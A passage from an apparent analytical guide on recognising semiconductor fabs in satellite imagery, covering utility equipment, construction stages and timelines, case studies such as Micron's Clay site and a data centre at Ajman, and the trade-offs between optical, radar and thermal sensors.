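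The unloading bays are more useful because they are permanent. A chemical store typically has a few bays, often under a canopy, with drains or kerbs to contain spills, instead of the long row of docks at a distribution warehouse. Operators keep acids, alkalis and solvents in separate rooms or buildings. The plans for TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, include buildings for chemical lorries, a separate system for speciality gases and a hazardous waste building, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024).

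Silane needs more caution because a leak doesn't always catch fire at once. Sometimes the gas collects first and then explodes, which is much worse in a closed room. Many operators therefore keep the larger containers in the open or under an open-sided shelter, away from other buildings and sometimes behind fire walls. An image can show a small, isolated shelter with a pipe leading towards the fab, but not that the gas inside is silane.

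### Water, cooling and power

The equipment that makes a fab's ultrapure water, mainly filters, membranes and resin beds, is nearly always indoors, so an analyst is more likely to see large storage tanks outside. Wastewater treatment can be easier to recognise if it has open basins or round settling tanks. At TSMC's site, separate systems would treat acid waste, ammonia, fluoride and the alkaline liquid that develops the resist. A fab may therefore have more medium-sized tanks than a town's sewage works, which mostly treats one mixed stream.

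Each central utility building at Clay would be about 22 m tall, half the height of the fab, with a footprint of 41,000 m². Smaller fabs need much less. Stantec's *Building 39 Central Utility Plant Building 51X* describes a plant of only 5,388 m² that supplies chilled and hot water, compressed air and ultrapure water to a research fab. The utility building can look plain. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, are easier to identify because they have rows of large round fans on top, and they may also show up in thermal images.

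NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Intel Ocotillo* estimates that three of the fabs on Intel's campus at Ocotillo, Arizona, would together use up to 8.5 GWh a day, an average of about 354 megawatts. The local utility built a dedicated substation and 230-kilovolt lines to supply the site. Each fab at Clay would have its own electrical yard of about 16,000 m².

A fab also needs backup generators, because a power cut could ruin wafers and stop the fans that remove dangerous gases. The first two fabs at Clay would have more than 80 emergency engines. These would be inside the central utility buildings, so an analyst would not find rows of outdoor generators. The engines' exhaust pipes would stand in groups of two or three.

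### A key for fabs

The table below combines these features. The sizes of whole yards and buildings come mainly from the plans for Clay, and those of individual pieces of equipment are typical industrial dimensions. The ground sample distances are untested estimates. They assume that an analyst needs about five pixels across the narrowest part that makes an object recognisable, so an 8 m fan needs 1.6 m pixels. Poor light or clutter would require smaller pixels.

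| Feature | Function | Shape and size from above | Ground sample distance | Other places that have it |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Exhaust ducts | Carry acid, alkaline and solvent exhaust to treatment | Parallel pipes 1.5–2 m wide across a roof | 0.3 m | Chemical, drug and metal-plating plants |
| Scrubbers and stacks | Clean the exhaust and release it | Vessels about 3 m across; stacks about 1.5 m wide, often in pairs | 0.6 m for vessels, 0.3 m for stacks | Chemical works, plating plants, incinerators |
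| Air-separation column | Makes nitrogen, oxygen and argon | Tower about 4 m wide and over 50 m tall, with a long thin shadow | 0.8 m; about 3 m for a clear shadow | Steelworks, refineries, gas suppliers |
| Liquid gas tanks | Hold reserves of nitrogen, oxygen or argon | Pale cylinders about 3 m across, usually upright | 0.6 m | Hospitals, food factories, metalworks |
| Hydrogen trailers | Deliver and store hydrogen | Bundles of tubes about 12 m long and 2.5 m wide | 0.5 m | Refineries, glassworks, fuel stations |
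| Chemical stores | Hold and pump acids, alkalis and solvents | Low buildings with a few tanker bays; about 24,000 m² each at Clay | 0.5 m for the bays | Chemical, drug and battery plants |
| Silane store | Keeps a gas that ignites in air away from buildings | Small open-sided shelter, sometimes with thick walls | 0.5 m; contents not visible | Display and solar factories, gas depots |
| Water treatment | Purifies incoming water and cleans wastewater | Tanks, rectangular basins and round settling tanks about 20 m across | 4 m for settling tanks | Sewage works, paper mills, food factories |
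| Central utility building | Supplies cooling, heating and compressed air | Large block beside the fab, up to 41,000 m² | 1 m for roof equipment | Hospitals, universities, large factories |
| Cooling towers | Release heat by evaporating water | Rows of round fans about 8 m across | 1.6 m | Power stations, data centres, refineries |
| Substation | Lowers the voltage of incoming electricity | Fenced yard with transformers about 5 m wide; 16,000 m² at Clay | 1 m | Data centres, steelworks, the public grid |
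| Backup generators | Supply power during a failure | Rows of container-like boxes about 3 m wide | 0.6 m | Data centres, hospitals |

Most of the distinctive equipment can be identified only in images with pixels of 0.8 m or smaller. A coarser image can show an extensive industrial yard, and sometimes a gas column's shadow, but little that would distinguish a fab from other sites that use a lot of power and water.

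### Equipment that may be somewhere else

Missing equipment is often poor evidence that a building isn't a fab. At TSMC's site, two gas suppliers were building plants at the western end, away from where an analyst might look first. The columns at Boise would also supply Micron's older research buildings, so a fab can get its gas from a column beside a different building. In districts with several fabs, a gas company may supply them all by pipeline from one plant, leaving each fab with only a few tanks or a small metering station.

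Other companies and public bodies can provide much of the remaining utility service. TSMC's electricity supplier planned shared diesel generators for the second fab, which would then need none of its own. Onondaga County would treat industrial wastewater from Clay on a separate site. TSMC's permit didn't require its large water-recycling plant until June 2028, about three years after the first fab was due to begin volume production. A busy fab may therefore still lack some of its planned water treatment.

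A company can also put the equipment indoors. At Ocotillo, Intel houses wastewater treatment inside its utility plants and emergency generators in two dedicated buildings. About 7.7 km of the site's new power lines run underground and 4.3 km overhead, so an analyst might not be able to follow pylons all the way to the fab.

A fab can buy chilled water from a neighbour, but it can't practically send its exhaust through kilometres of duct. If sharp images from several angles show no stacks, vents or rooftop exhaust equipment, that is stronger evidence against a working fab than a missing gas column. It isn't proof, because a low wall around the roof can hide short stacks in oblique views, and the stacks can look like ordinary ventilation from directly above.

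### Reading the equipment together

Few places other than fabs need a gas column, a row of cooling towers and a group of acid tanks around one enormous building with hardly any windows. The main exceptions are display and solar factories, because they use many of the same gases and chemicals. On its own, a gas column could belong to a steelworks, a row of cooling towers to a data centre and a group of acid tanks to a plating factory.

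But some items in the table overlap as evidence. The substation, cooling towers and generators mostly follow from the site's heavy use of electricity, so once an analyst has seen two of them, the third adds little. A scrubber bank or a chemical store adds more because it reflects a different need, and a large data centre has no obvious use for either. The later discussion of likelihood ratios covers how much weight to give each feature.

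Pipe racks help show which building the surrounding equipment serves. At the research fab Stantec describes, a trestle (a raised frame for pipes) connects the fab to its utility plant. The design allows for lines carrying pyrophoric (self-igniting) gases such as silane. If racks from a gas yard, a chemical store and a utility building all end at the same large building, that building probably uses what they supply. If they end somewhere else, the analyst may have picked the wrong building. A missing rack is less informative, because pipes can also run underground.

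A fab's services tend to surround and converge on the production building, whereas a uranium mill is laid out as a chain of steps that the ore moves through. The mill study's approach to copper still applies. If a site matches most of the fab key but has a large structure that a fab wouldn't need, such as a blast furnace next to the gas column, that structure may explain the rest of the site better than a fab would.

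### An annotated campus

Clay is a good example because the published plan lists components that an analyst could check each label against. The campus isn't finished, so this exercise uses a plan rather than a real image. Anyone checking the site during construction should also use newer drawings, such as the revised set Micron (2025) presented to the town's planning board in October 2025.

Suppose the campus is complete and a satellite takes a sharp image of it with a ground sample distance of 0.3 m. The image shows four huge connected blocks in a row from west to east. The analyst labels them possible fabs because of their size, height and connecting structures, and the plan confirms that they are fabs.

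Thin towers north of the blocks cast shadows just over 200 pixels long when the sun is at 40°. The analyst labels this area as air separation, and the plan confirms this, listing four bulk gas yards there that would extract oxygen, argon and nitrogen from the air. The fenced yards of electrical equipment on the north side of the fabs are also easy to identify. They match the four planned substations, though on their own they could equally belong to a data centre.

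A wide building about half as tall as the fabs has cooling equipment and groups of small exhaust pipes. It is a central utility building, though that name doesn't cover all its functions. Besides heating and cooling equipment, the planned buildings would contain generators, water purification equipment, and systems that deliver chemicals and speciality gases.

Pairs of matching buildings stand between the first and second fabs and between the third and fourth. Their position and tanker bays suggest that they are chemical stores, and the plan's label for them, "hazardous process materials buildings", supports this. The plan gives 525,000 square feet for each of the eight buildings, but its total of 2.1 million square feet implies that this figure is for a pair, which is about 24,000 m² per building. An analyst could catch this mistake by measuring the roofs.

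The ponds are the feature an analyst is most likely to misidentify. The plan has 15 areas for managing rainwater, covering about 270,000 m² in total, and many of them are ponds, which look like wastewater treatment beside a factory that uses so much water. Much of the actual water treatment would be in large buildings with solar panels on their roofs, which could easily be mistaken for warehouses from above.

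Even a full permit application can leave the number and function of a fab's support buildings unclear. New York's regulator had to ask Micron how many wastewater plants the first two fabs would have, because parts of the application seemed to indicate one and the site drawing showed two. Micron confirmed there would be two. The regulator also couldn't verify what would happen in the hazardous materials buildings, and Micron replied that they would process some waste as well as store chemicals. An analyst who has only an image shouldn't be much more specific than "probable chemical store".

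## What construction reveals, stage by stage

Before a fab's roof goes on, satellites can photograph the columns and floors that the finished building hides. An analyst who is unsure about a building can often check archived images of its construction.

### From bare ground to a closed building

Contractors build a fab from the bottom up, so the stages come in much the same order at every site, although they overlap across a large building.

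| Stage | What it looks like from above | Where else an analyst might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Felled trees, bare soil, haul roads, new ponds | Almost any large project |
| Piling and foundations | Drilling rigs with long thin shadows, pits, rows of footings, pale new concrete | Tall buildings and heavy industry |
| Subfab columns | A dense grid of thick columns, with several cranes | Display plants, multi-storey car parks |
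| Waffle slab | A broad pale deck above ground level, perhaps with a fine, regular texture | Display plants |
| Roof trusses | Deep parallel steel frames that cast striped shadows on the deck | Exhibition halls, hangars, other large factories |
| Cladding | Roof and walls cover the interior | Any large building |
| Utilities | Gas columns, tanks, cooling towers and pipe bridges appear | Depends on the equipment |
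| Fitting-out | Little change to the building; full car parks, crates and lorries | Data centres and other factories |

Clearing is the easiest stage to see, but it gives almost no clue to what the factory will make. Work at Micron's site in Clay began in January 2026, according to *Bechtel to build $100bn semiconductor plant, biggest in US* (Quirke, 2026). Particle.news' *Micron Sets Jan. 16 Groundbreaking for New York Megafab* reports that Micron had to fell hundreds of acres of trees by 31 March, because rules protecting endangered bats forbid cutting from April to October. The site also needed roughly 6.9 million m³ of fill, enough to cover a square kilometre nearly 7 m deep. Crews finished the clearing in March (CNY Signal, 2026). Even 100 acres is about 4,000 pixels at a ground sample distance of 10 m, so free imagery would be enough to date the clearing, but not to tell the site from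 a future warehouse park.

Foundations are a little more informative. Micron (2026) listed mass excavation as under way at Clay in May, and *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (Obando, 2026) dates the first pour to July. A fab uses an unusual amount of concrete. ENR, an American construction magazine, gives about 92,000 m³ for Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona, which has a floor area of about 121,000 m². A 20 cm floor slab for a warehouse of that area would use about 24,000 m³. Images can't show the volume directly, but they can show months of pouring and, at some sites, a temporary concrete plant.

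Terafab, the chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla are building in Grimes County, Texas, reached this stage in September 2026. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) describes drone photographs of concrete footings on a large rectangular section of foundation, with steel reinforcement ready for the next pour. Tree clearing had spread since a flight on 11 September. A satellite image with 0.3 m pixels would probably also show the footings, but not the individual steel bars, which are only a few centimetres thick.

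A fab starts to look different from a warehouse when the subfab columns go up. *Intel Ohio $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab Construction*, an article on a construction trade website, describes the order of work for a pair of fabs. Crews finish the foundations and subfab concrete in both buildings before any steel arrives. They then raise the first building's steel to the cleanroom floor, add its roof steel and cladding, and close the walls before fitting out the interior. The article isn't a strong source, but this order is consistent with the structure Charlton describes.

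The column grid is probably the most useful thing to measure. At 0.3 m resolution, each column in Brownjohn's 9 by 8 m grid is about three pixels wide and about 30 pixels from its neighbours. A warehouse more often has slender steel columns 12 to 18 m apart on a slab that rests on the ground. Over 40,000 m², the fab grid would have about 560 columns and a warehouse with 15 m bays about 180. The grid is less useful for telling a fab from a multi-storey data centre, which may also need closely spaced columns to carry its heavy floors.

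The waffle slab, whose openings let air down into the subfab, is hard to recognise in satellite imagery. An opening half a metre wide is less than two pixels across at 0.3 m resolution, and workers may cover the openings for safety. An analyst is more likely to see a plain concrete deck, perhaps with a faint texture. The deck's height above the ground and the dense columns under its unfinished edge are better evidence than the texture.

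A pipe bridge between a fab and its central utility building may be missing from one image and nearly complete in the next, because workers can assemble much of it elsewhere. Slides on prefabricated building parts from Town + Gown (2022), a New York City construction research programme, include two of these bridges, both multi-tier trestles, one for heating and cooling pipes and the other for process pipes.

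### The long fitting-out

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, divides fab construction into three phases: the structure and outer shell, the mechanical and electrical fit-out, and the installation of production machines. Most of the work in the second and third phases is out of sight. JE Dunn, an American contractor, describes crews preparing connections in the subfab and under the raised floor before the machines arrive. The main outdoor needs it mentions are delivery docks and space for uncrating.

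Tom's Hardware (2025) reports a schedule under which builders would complete the first Clay fab in 2028 and production would start in about 2030. The roof and walls would look finished for much of that time. An analyst who took a closed roof as a sign that production had started could be wrong by two years, or by more if the owner left the building empty, as happened at RFAB.

The arrival of the machines is easy to miss. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that one EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers on 20 lorries and three cargo planes. The lorries could come and go between two satellite passes, and the containers would not show what was inside. Fab 42 has 1,300 machines. If they arrived evenly over 18 months, there would be between two and three a day, so traffic at the docks would be steady and no single delivery would stand out.

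Car parks may be a better sign that work continues. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* says a typical fab takes 6,000 construction workers. If 3,000 of them were on site in separate cars, and each car took up 25 m² including lanes, the cars would fill 75,000 m², or 750 pixels at 10 m resolution. A large car park that stays full for a year beside an apparently finished building suggests a long fitting-out. It doesn't identify the machines inside, and a big data centre can need as many workers.

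### How long the whole project takes

VerWey, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy research group, analysed about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. The figures exclude the time before construction, when companies seek permits, and expansions of existing fabs.

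| Project or group | Period measured | Duration |
|---|---|---:|
| New fabs in Japan, 1990–2020 | Construction start to production | 584 days |
| South Korea | Same | 620 days |
| Taiwan | Same | 654 days |
| China | Same | 701 days |
| The Americas | Same | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | Same | 781 days |
| United States, 2010–2020 only | Same | 918 days |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | Time to "deliver" the fab | 3.5 years |
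| Micron's first fab at Clay | Planned construction, 2026–2030 | Just over 4 years |
| Large data centres | Concept to commissioning | 18–30 months |

These averages describe past projects and don't reliably predict how long a fab started now will take. The average American project took 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the Chinese average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Size made less difference than one might expect, as Chinese fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 days on average, slightly less than Chinese fabs as a whole.

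The figure for Fab 52 comes from the *Semiconductors* web page of Jacobs, the engineering firm that designed the fab. Jacobs says the fab was delivered in "just 3.5 years", or about 1,280 days. That is well above even the recent American average, though Jacobs doesn't define "delivered" and may use a different end point from VerWey's. ENR gives 2021 as the start of work, so 3.5 years would end between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

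The Central New York Business Journal reports a revised schedule for Clay that runs from the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030. *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) also gives 2030 for the first wafers. In Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, Exyte says a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. It attributes the difference to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. Only the latter would show up in satellite images, as slower progress on the ground.

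Total construction time is a weak way to distinguish fabs from data centres. VerWey's worldwide average for fabs is about 22 months, within the 18 to 30 months for data centres, though the data centre figure also includes planning. Plain warehouses commonly go up in a year or less, so a site where heavy work continues into a second year is less likely to be one. In the United States, construction that continues into a fourth year points somewhat towards a fab, but a fab in Japan or Taiwan might have opened long before then. A delayed data centre could also take more than three years.

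### How long the interior is open to view

The most useful period for identifying a fab begins when the subfab columns rise and ends when the roof covers the slab. At Clay, Micron poured the first concrete in July 2026, and on the schedule in Tom's Hardware builders would complete the first fab in 2028, one and a half to two and a half years later. The identification period must be well short of that, because the columns come after the foundations and the roof goes on before the building is complete.

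Builders can also work much faster. PCI, an American trade body for precast concrete, describes a factory with a cleanroom of about 8,400 m² whose structure went up in under two months, though it may not have made chips. The project took just over 11 months from the start of construction to first production, a record at the time. Three plants supplied nearly 1,500 precast concrete pieces.

As a rough guess, some of the interior grid of a large fab is open to the sky for two to twelve months. Any one part of the slab may be open for only a few weeks, because crews can roof one end of the building while pouring concrete at the other. A single image taken during this overlap can show columns, slab and trusses side by side.

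### The steel at Ajman

The best published demonstration of this kind of monitoring is of a data centre. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2026, follows a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna Data Centers, planned 20 data halls with a footprint of 100,000 m². The study compares eight images from May 2024 to November 2025 with the company's announcements.

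Khazna's first claim, that it had broken ground, was accurate. It made the announcement on 15 October 2024, and a free image with 10 m pixels from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. A sharper image from a month later shows that the strip was the start of a paved road.

On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows large areas of bare ground at the eastern end, where crews had not yet finished the foundations. That image predates the announcement by 18 days, so it is not quite conclusive on its own, but later images are stronger evidence against the claim. Images from 28 May and 10 June show a paler covering, probably concrete slabs, over the foundation's dark base layer. On 22 August, four months after the announcement, the metal frame was only nearing completion and the easternmost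 part of the foundation was still exposed. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images contradict the claim if the term has its ordinary meaning.

Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for an initial phase. The images fit the later date much better.

The study draws eight stages from this case: site clearing, data hall planning, foundation work, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Planning leaves no mark on the ground until foundation work begins. The other stages before commissioning apply to fabs with little change, as does the method of checking dated claims against dated images, but the timings do not. A fab also has subfab columns and a waffle slab, built between the foundations and the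 roof steel, and a long period of machine installation before commissioning.

The study also suggests that images of a data hall's foundations could show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold, and so help to estimate its capacity. A fab's column grid is a much poorer guide to output, because it reflects the stiffness the floor needs and because owners rearrange production machines over the building's life.

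The Federation of American Scientists concludes that optical imagery is better for following the construction of data centres than for finding them. Construction changes a wide area, while a finished site changes little and may look too generic to identify. This conclusion is an experienced analyst's judgement from two case studies, not a test with measured recall, but it probably applies to fabs as well. Someone still has to pick out the right building site from thousands, and a fab site has few distinguishing features during clearing and early foundation work. Software that flags new construction could shorten the list but could not identify which site is a fab.

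### Announcements at Clay and Terafab

Construction can run ahead of a company's announced schedule as well as behind it, so a milestone in a press release only roughly predicts what an image should show. Micron had told residents to expect the first concrete at Clay by September 2026, according to CNY Signal, but poured it in July.

News reports disagree about when Terafab broke ground. KTRH's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) reported the groundbreaking on 13 August. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported one in early December, when the developer had filed permits for a first phase worth more than $16.8 billion. The concrete footings in the September photographs show that substantial work had started well before December.

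The reported size is even less certain. KTRH gives 100 million square feet, or about 9.3 million m², while Jin gives over 900,000 m² for the main complex. Even the smaller figure is about eight times the footprint of one Clay fab. One report may contain a unit conversion error, or the two figures may cover different parts of the project. An analyst could measure the footprint once the full foundation is visible, but the total floor area would also depend on the number of levels. KTRH also reports that the building would include advanced packaging, so not all of it would be a fab in the strict sense. The floors and column spacing might therefore differ between parts of the building.

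### The chance of missing the slab

Suppose an analyst is watching a known site where the slab will be exposed for 60 days. A satellite passes every 5 days, and 30 per cent of passes are clear. That gives 12 passes, each with a 70 per cent chance of cloud. If the passes are independent, the chance that all 12 are cloudy is

0.7¹² ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4 per cent.

The chance of missing the slab is (1 − c)^(T/r), where c is the share of passes that are clear, T is the number of days the slab is exposed and r is the revisit time in days. This chance rises quickly when the slab is exposed for less time or the weather gets worse.

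| Slab exposed for | Passes | 50% of passes clear | 30% clear | 10% clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 days | 12 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 28% |
| 30 days | 6 | 1.6% | 12% | 53% |
| 15 days | 3 | 13% | 34% | 73% |

Real passes aren't independent, because cloudy weather can last for days and is more common in some seasons. If each successive pair of passes had the same weather, 12 passes would provide only six independent chances, and the risk in the first example would rise from 1.4 to 12 per cent.

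Seasons can make it worse still. Imagine a place where 55 per cent of passes are clear in the dry half of the year and 5 per cent in the wet half. The annual average is still 30 per cent. If the 60-day window is equally likely to fall entirely in either season, the chance of missing the slab is

½ × 0.45¹² + ½ × 0.95¹² ≈ 0.27.

That is about 27 per cent, nearly 20 times the original answer, and almost all of it comes from the wet season. An analyst should therefore use the cloud record for the months when the slab is likely to be open rather than the yearly average.

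The calculation also assumes that every clear pass produces an image sharp enough to show the slab, but high-resolution satellites often photograph a site only when a customer requests it. At Ajman, which has a desert climate, the sharp images in the Federation of American Scientists' study have a 138-day gap, from 16 November 2024 to 3 April 2025. A 60-day window could have fallen entirely within that gap, even under clear skies. Ordering images in advance would reduce this risk, and radar could cover some of the cloudy periods, but neither would help much if the builder put a temporary cover over the slab.

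## Choosing between optical, radar and thermal imagery

A sharp optical image is usually the best single purchase for identifying a fab, because it shows the ducts, tanks and stacks around the building. Radar and thermal imagery give little idea of what a factory makes. Radar is most useful for following construction through cloud, and thermal imagery for checking whether a finished site is running.

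### The satellites available in late 2026

The table gives rounded figures for the finest images each system normally supplies. For the commercial systems, these are nominal values for good viewing conditions, and the revisit times are for a whole fleet. These figures change as operators launch and retire satellites, so a buyer should ask for current ones.

| System | Type | Ground sample distance | Revisit time | Access |
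|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | 5 days with two satellites | Free |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Optical and thermal | 15 m black-and-white, 30 m colour, 100 m thermal | 8 days with both | Free |
| Planet | Optical | About 3 m routinely, 0.3–0.5 m to order | About daily at 3 m | Paid, some free or trial access |
| Vantor (formerly Maxar) | Optical | 0.3 m | Daily or better | Paid, some free or trial access |
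| Airbus | Optical | 0.3 m | About daily | Paid, some free or trial access |
| BlackSky | Optical | 0.35 m from the newest satellites, about 1 m from older ones | Several times a day | Paid |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | 10 m pixels, but only about 20 m of real detail | 6 days with two satellites, 12 with one | Free |
| ICEYE | Radar | About 0.25 m in the sharpest modes | Daily or better | Paid |
| Umbra | Radar | About 0.25 m in the sharpest modes | About daily | Paid, some free samples |
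| SatVu | Thermal | 3.5 m | No firm figure for the present fleet | Paid |

Satellites that provide free imagery photograph nearly all land whenever they pass over it. The sharpest commercial satellites could have photographed a site every day, but their archives may hold only one image a year if few customers requested images of the site.

The supply of satellite imagery is still growing. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that BAE Systems will build the bodies of new Vantor satellites in the 20 cm class. Emirates 24|7's *Space42 expands Earth observation capabilities with three new satellites* (2026) reports that the Emirati company Space42 now has five radar satellites and developed the latest three with ICEYE.

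### What optical images show at each level of detail

An optical satellite usually has one black-and-white (panchromatic) band and several colour bands. The black-and-white band collects light over a wide range of wavelengths, so its pixels can be smaller. Pan-sharpening software combines the two into a sharp colour image. In a typical 0.3 m colour image, the colour comes from pixels about 1.2 m across. A stack 1.5 m wide, for example, takes some of its apparent colour from the roof around it, so an analyst should identify such small objects by shape and shadow.

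| Ground sample distance | During construction | At the finished fab | Still missing or unclear |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Clearing, earthworks, the spread of the roof | Main building's outline, ponds, large car parks | Nearly all process equipment |
| 3 m | Extent of the foundations, shadows of large cranes | Separate utility buildings, settling tanks, a gas column's shadow | Gas tanks, fans, loading bays |
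| 0.5 m | Columns as dots about two pixels wide, roof trusses | Gas tanks, scrubber vessels, cooling fans, hydrogen trailers, truck docks | Thin stacks and closely spaced ducts |
| 0.3 m | Columns about three pixels wide, footings | Stacks, ducts and most large pipes | Pipe contents and everything indoors |

The largest improvement comes from moving from 3 m to 0.5 m resolution. A gas tank 3 m wide covers about one pixel at 3 m and about 28 at 0.5 m. Moving to 0.3 m mainly helps with exhaust equipment, because a 1.5 m stack is then five pixels across instead of three. This can be worth paying for, since exhaust treatment is some of the better evidence for a fab.

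In *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, Krawec (2025) describes choosing images of the CFR-600, a Chinese reactor site. She wanted cloud-free, pan-sharpened images at 0.5 m from two dates, one in 2025 to show recent work and operation, and one in late 2022, when the second reactor's main building was under construction and still exposed. An analyst studying a fab should choose dates the same way, because a 0.5 m image of the open column grid may be more useful than a 0.3 m image of the closed roof.

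Tilting the view to show the walls makes the pixels larger. At 30° from vertical, a pixel that would be 0.3 m wide from directly overhead is about 0.35 m in one direction and 0.4 m in the other. This loss of detail is acceptable when checking whether a 45 m wall has windows, but a more vertical view is better for counting stacks.

Optical images can also show signs of heat. Snow may melt early on a warm building, and a white plume may form above a cooling tower. But plumes depend on the weather, because moist air condenses readily on a cold, damp day and may leave no visible trace on a warm, dry one. Krawec similarly warns that the lack of a steam plume at the CFR-600 doesn't mean the reactor is off.

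Even on a clear day in the northern hemisphere, a tall fab's long winter shadow can hide a gas yard on its north side.

### How radar makes a picture

A radar satellite sends pulses out to one side and times their echoes. Sentinel-1 uses waves about 5.6 cm long, and ICEYE and Umbra use waves of about 3 cm. These are more than a thousand times the width of a cloud droplet, so cloud hardly affects them, though very heavy rain can weaken the shorter ones. A small antenna alone would give a blurred picture, so the satellite combines the echoes it collects along a stretch of its orbit to simulate a very long antenna. This simulated antenna is the "synthetic aperture" in synthetic aperture radar.

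Smooth surfaces such as still water or new tarmac reflect the radar pulse away from the satellite and look dark. Rough soil scatters some of it back and looks grey. *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (Harner, Groener and Pritt, 2020) explains that the brightest echoes come from metal and corners. Where a wall meets the ground, the pulse can bounce off both surfaces and return to the satellite.

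In a sharp radar image, a fab might have a fairly dark roof dotted with bright equipment, a bright line along the foot of the wall facing the satellite, and bright clusters at the substation and gas yard. The line fades if the wall isn't roughly parallel to the satellite's path, because the double bounce then sends the signal in another direction. This alone can make two images of the same fab look quite different.

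Tall buildings also appear to lean towards the satellite. Radar places each echo by its distance, and the top of a wall is closer to the satellite than the foot, so its echo arrives first. This effect is called layover. On level ground it shifts the top by

h / tan θ

where h is the height and θ is the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. For a 45 m fab and an angle of 35°, the shift is about 64 m. Echoes from the wall and the edge of the roof then mix with those from anything within 64 m of the building on that side, perhaps a chemical store. On the far side, the building blocks the beam and leaves a shadow of h × tan θ, or about 32 m. A second image from the opposite direction can recover much of what the first one lost.

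Layover can sometimes help an analyst estimate a structure's height from the length of its bright streak. A lone gas column 52 m high would produce a streak about 74 m long at the same angle.

### Disturbed ground and settlement

Each radar pixel records the phase of the echo (the position of the wave in its cycle) as well as its strength. If a satellite returns to almost the same point in space and nothing on the ground has moved, the phases in the two images match closely from pixel to pixel. Coherence measures how well they match:

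γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the echoes from the same pixel in the two images, written as complex numbers to hold both strength and phase. The asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, and the sums run over a small block of pixels. Coherence lies between 0 and 1. Bare rock or an old concrete yard may stay close to 1 for weeks. Digging, dumping soil or driving over a surface lowers coherence by rearranging the small objects that produce the echo.

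A series of Sentinel-1 images can therefore show which parts of a building site crews disturbed in each 6- or 12-day interval, even if the changes are too small to see in an ordinary picture. The method works best in dry, bare places. Leaves move in the wind, so a forest has low coherence even before work starts. At a wooded site such as Micron's at Clay, removing the trees might cause no obvious drop in coherence. The clearer change would come later, when coherence rose over finished concrete and steel. Rain, snow and farming also reduce coherence.

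Phase can reveal very small movements where the surface stays coherent. If a point moves by a distance d along the line to the satellite, the phase changes by

Δφ = 4πd / λ

where λ is the wavelength. Suppose a concrete yard sinks by 10 mm. At an angle of 35°, it moves 8.2 mm further from the satellite, and with a wavelength of 56 mm the phase changes by about 105°, nearly a third of a full cycle. Water vapour in the air can cause errors of similar size in a single pair of images. Analysts use dozens of passes to average out these errors, and can then measure steady settlement to within a few millimetres a year. Sudden movements are harder, since a shift of 28 mm towards or away from the satellite brings the phase back to where it started.

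Radar measurements of settlement are more useful for tracking a fab's construction than for identifying the building. A fab on piers that reach bedrock should sink very little, while the deep fill around it may sink for years, but a warehouse on piles in the same fill would produce much the same pattern. Satellite radar also cannot check whether the floor is still enough for lithography, because the permitted vibrations are around a tenth of a micrometre, or one ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

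### Radar during cloudy construction

The earlier calculation gave a 28 per cent chance of missing a slab that is uncovered for 60 days if only 10 per cent of optical passes are clear. Two Sentinel-1 satellites would make about ten usable passes in that time, regardless of cloud cover. But their images would show only that something large and metallic was being built, because each 20 m resolution cell would contain several columns.

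A radar image with 0.25 m resolution might show the column tops, cranes and steel trusses as a regular pattern of bright points and lines. It would also have speckle, a graininess that occurs because echoes from small objects within a pixel add together or cancel out at random. It makes sense to watch Sentinel-1 images for the jump in brightness when steel arrives, then order a high-resolution radar image if the forecast is cloudy.

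Harner and colleagues used free Sentinel-1 radar images to judge whether known oil and gas well pads had drilling or fracturing equipment on them. They described each image by its texture, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and trained three kinds of classifier on 251 images. On 125 test images, the classifiers were right 94.2 to 96.6 per cent of the time.

Harner and colleagues drew the test images from the same five pads as the training images, so the scores don't show how well the method would work at a new site. They also labelled the images themselves, by eye. Because they were looking for the metal equipment that crowds a pad later, they labelled pad construction, including excavation and earthmoving, as "little/no activity". The first months of work on a fab might get the same label.

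Radar is poor at identifying a facility's purpose because unrelated equipment can give the same echo. A nitrogen tank and a water tank are both metal cylinders, and a row of scrubbers may be hard to tell from a row of air-conditioning units. Radar can confirm a building's size and height and the presence of metal equipment around it, but a sharp optical image can too and is much easier to interpret.

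### Roofs, stacks and cooling towers in thermal images

Thermal detectors respond more strongly to warmer areas, as eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging* describes, and processing can turn their signals into a map with a temperature for every pixel. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) stresses that this is the temperature of the surfaces the satellite can see, not of the air. The map also doesn't show the temperature inside a building.

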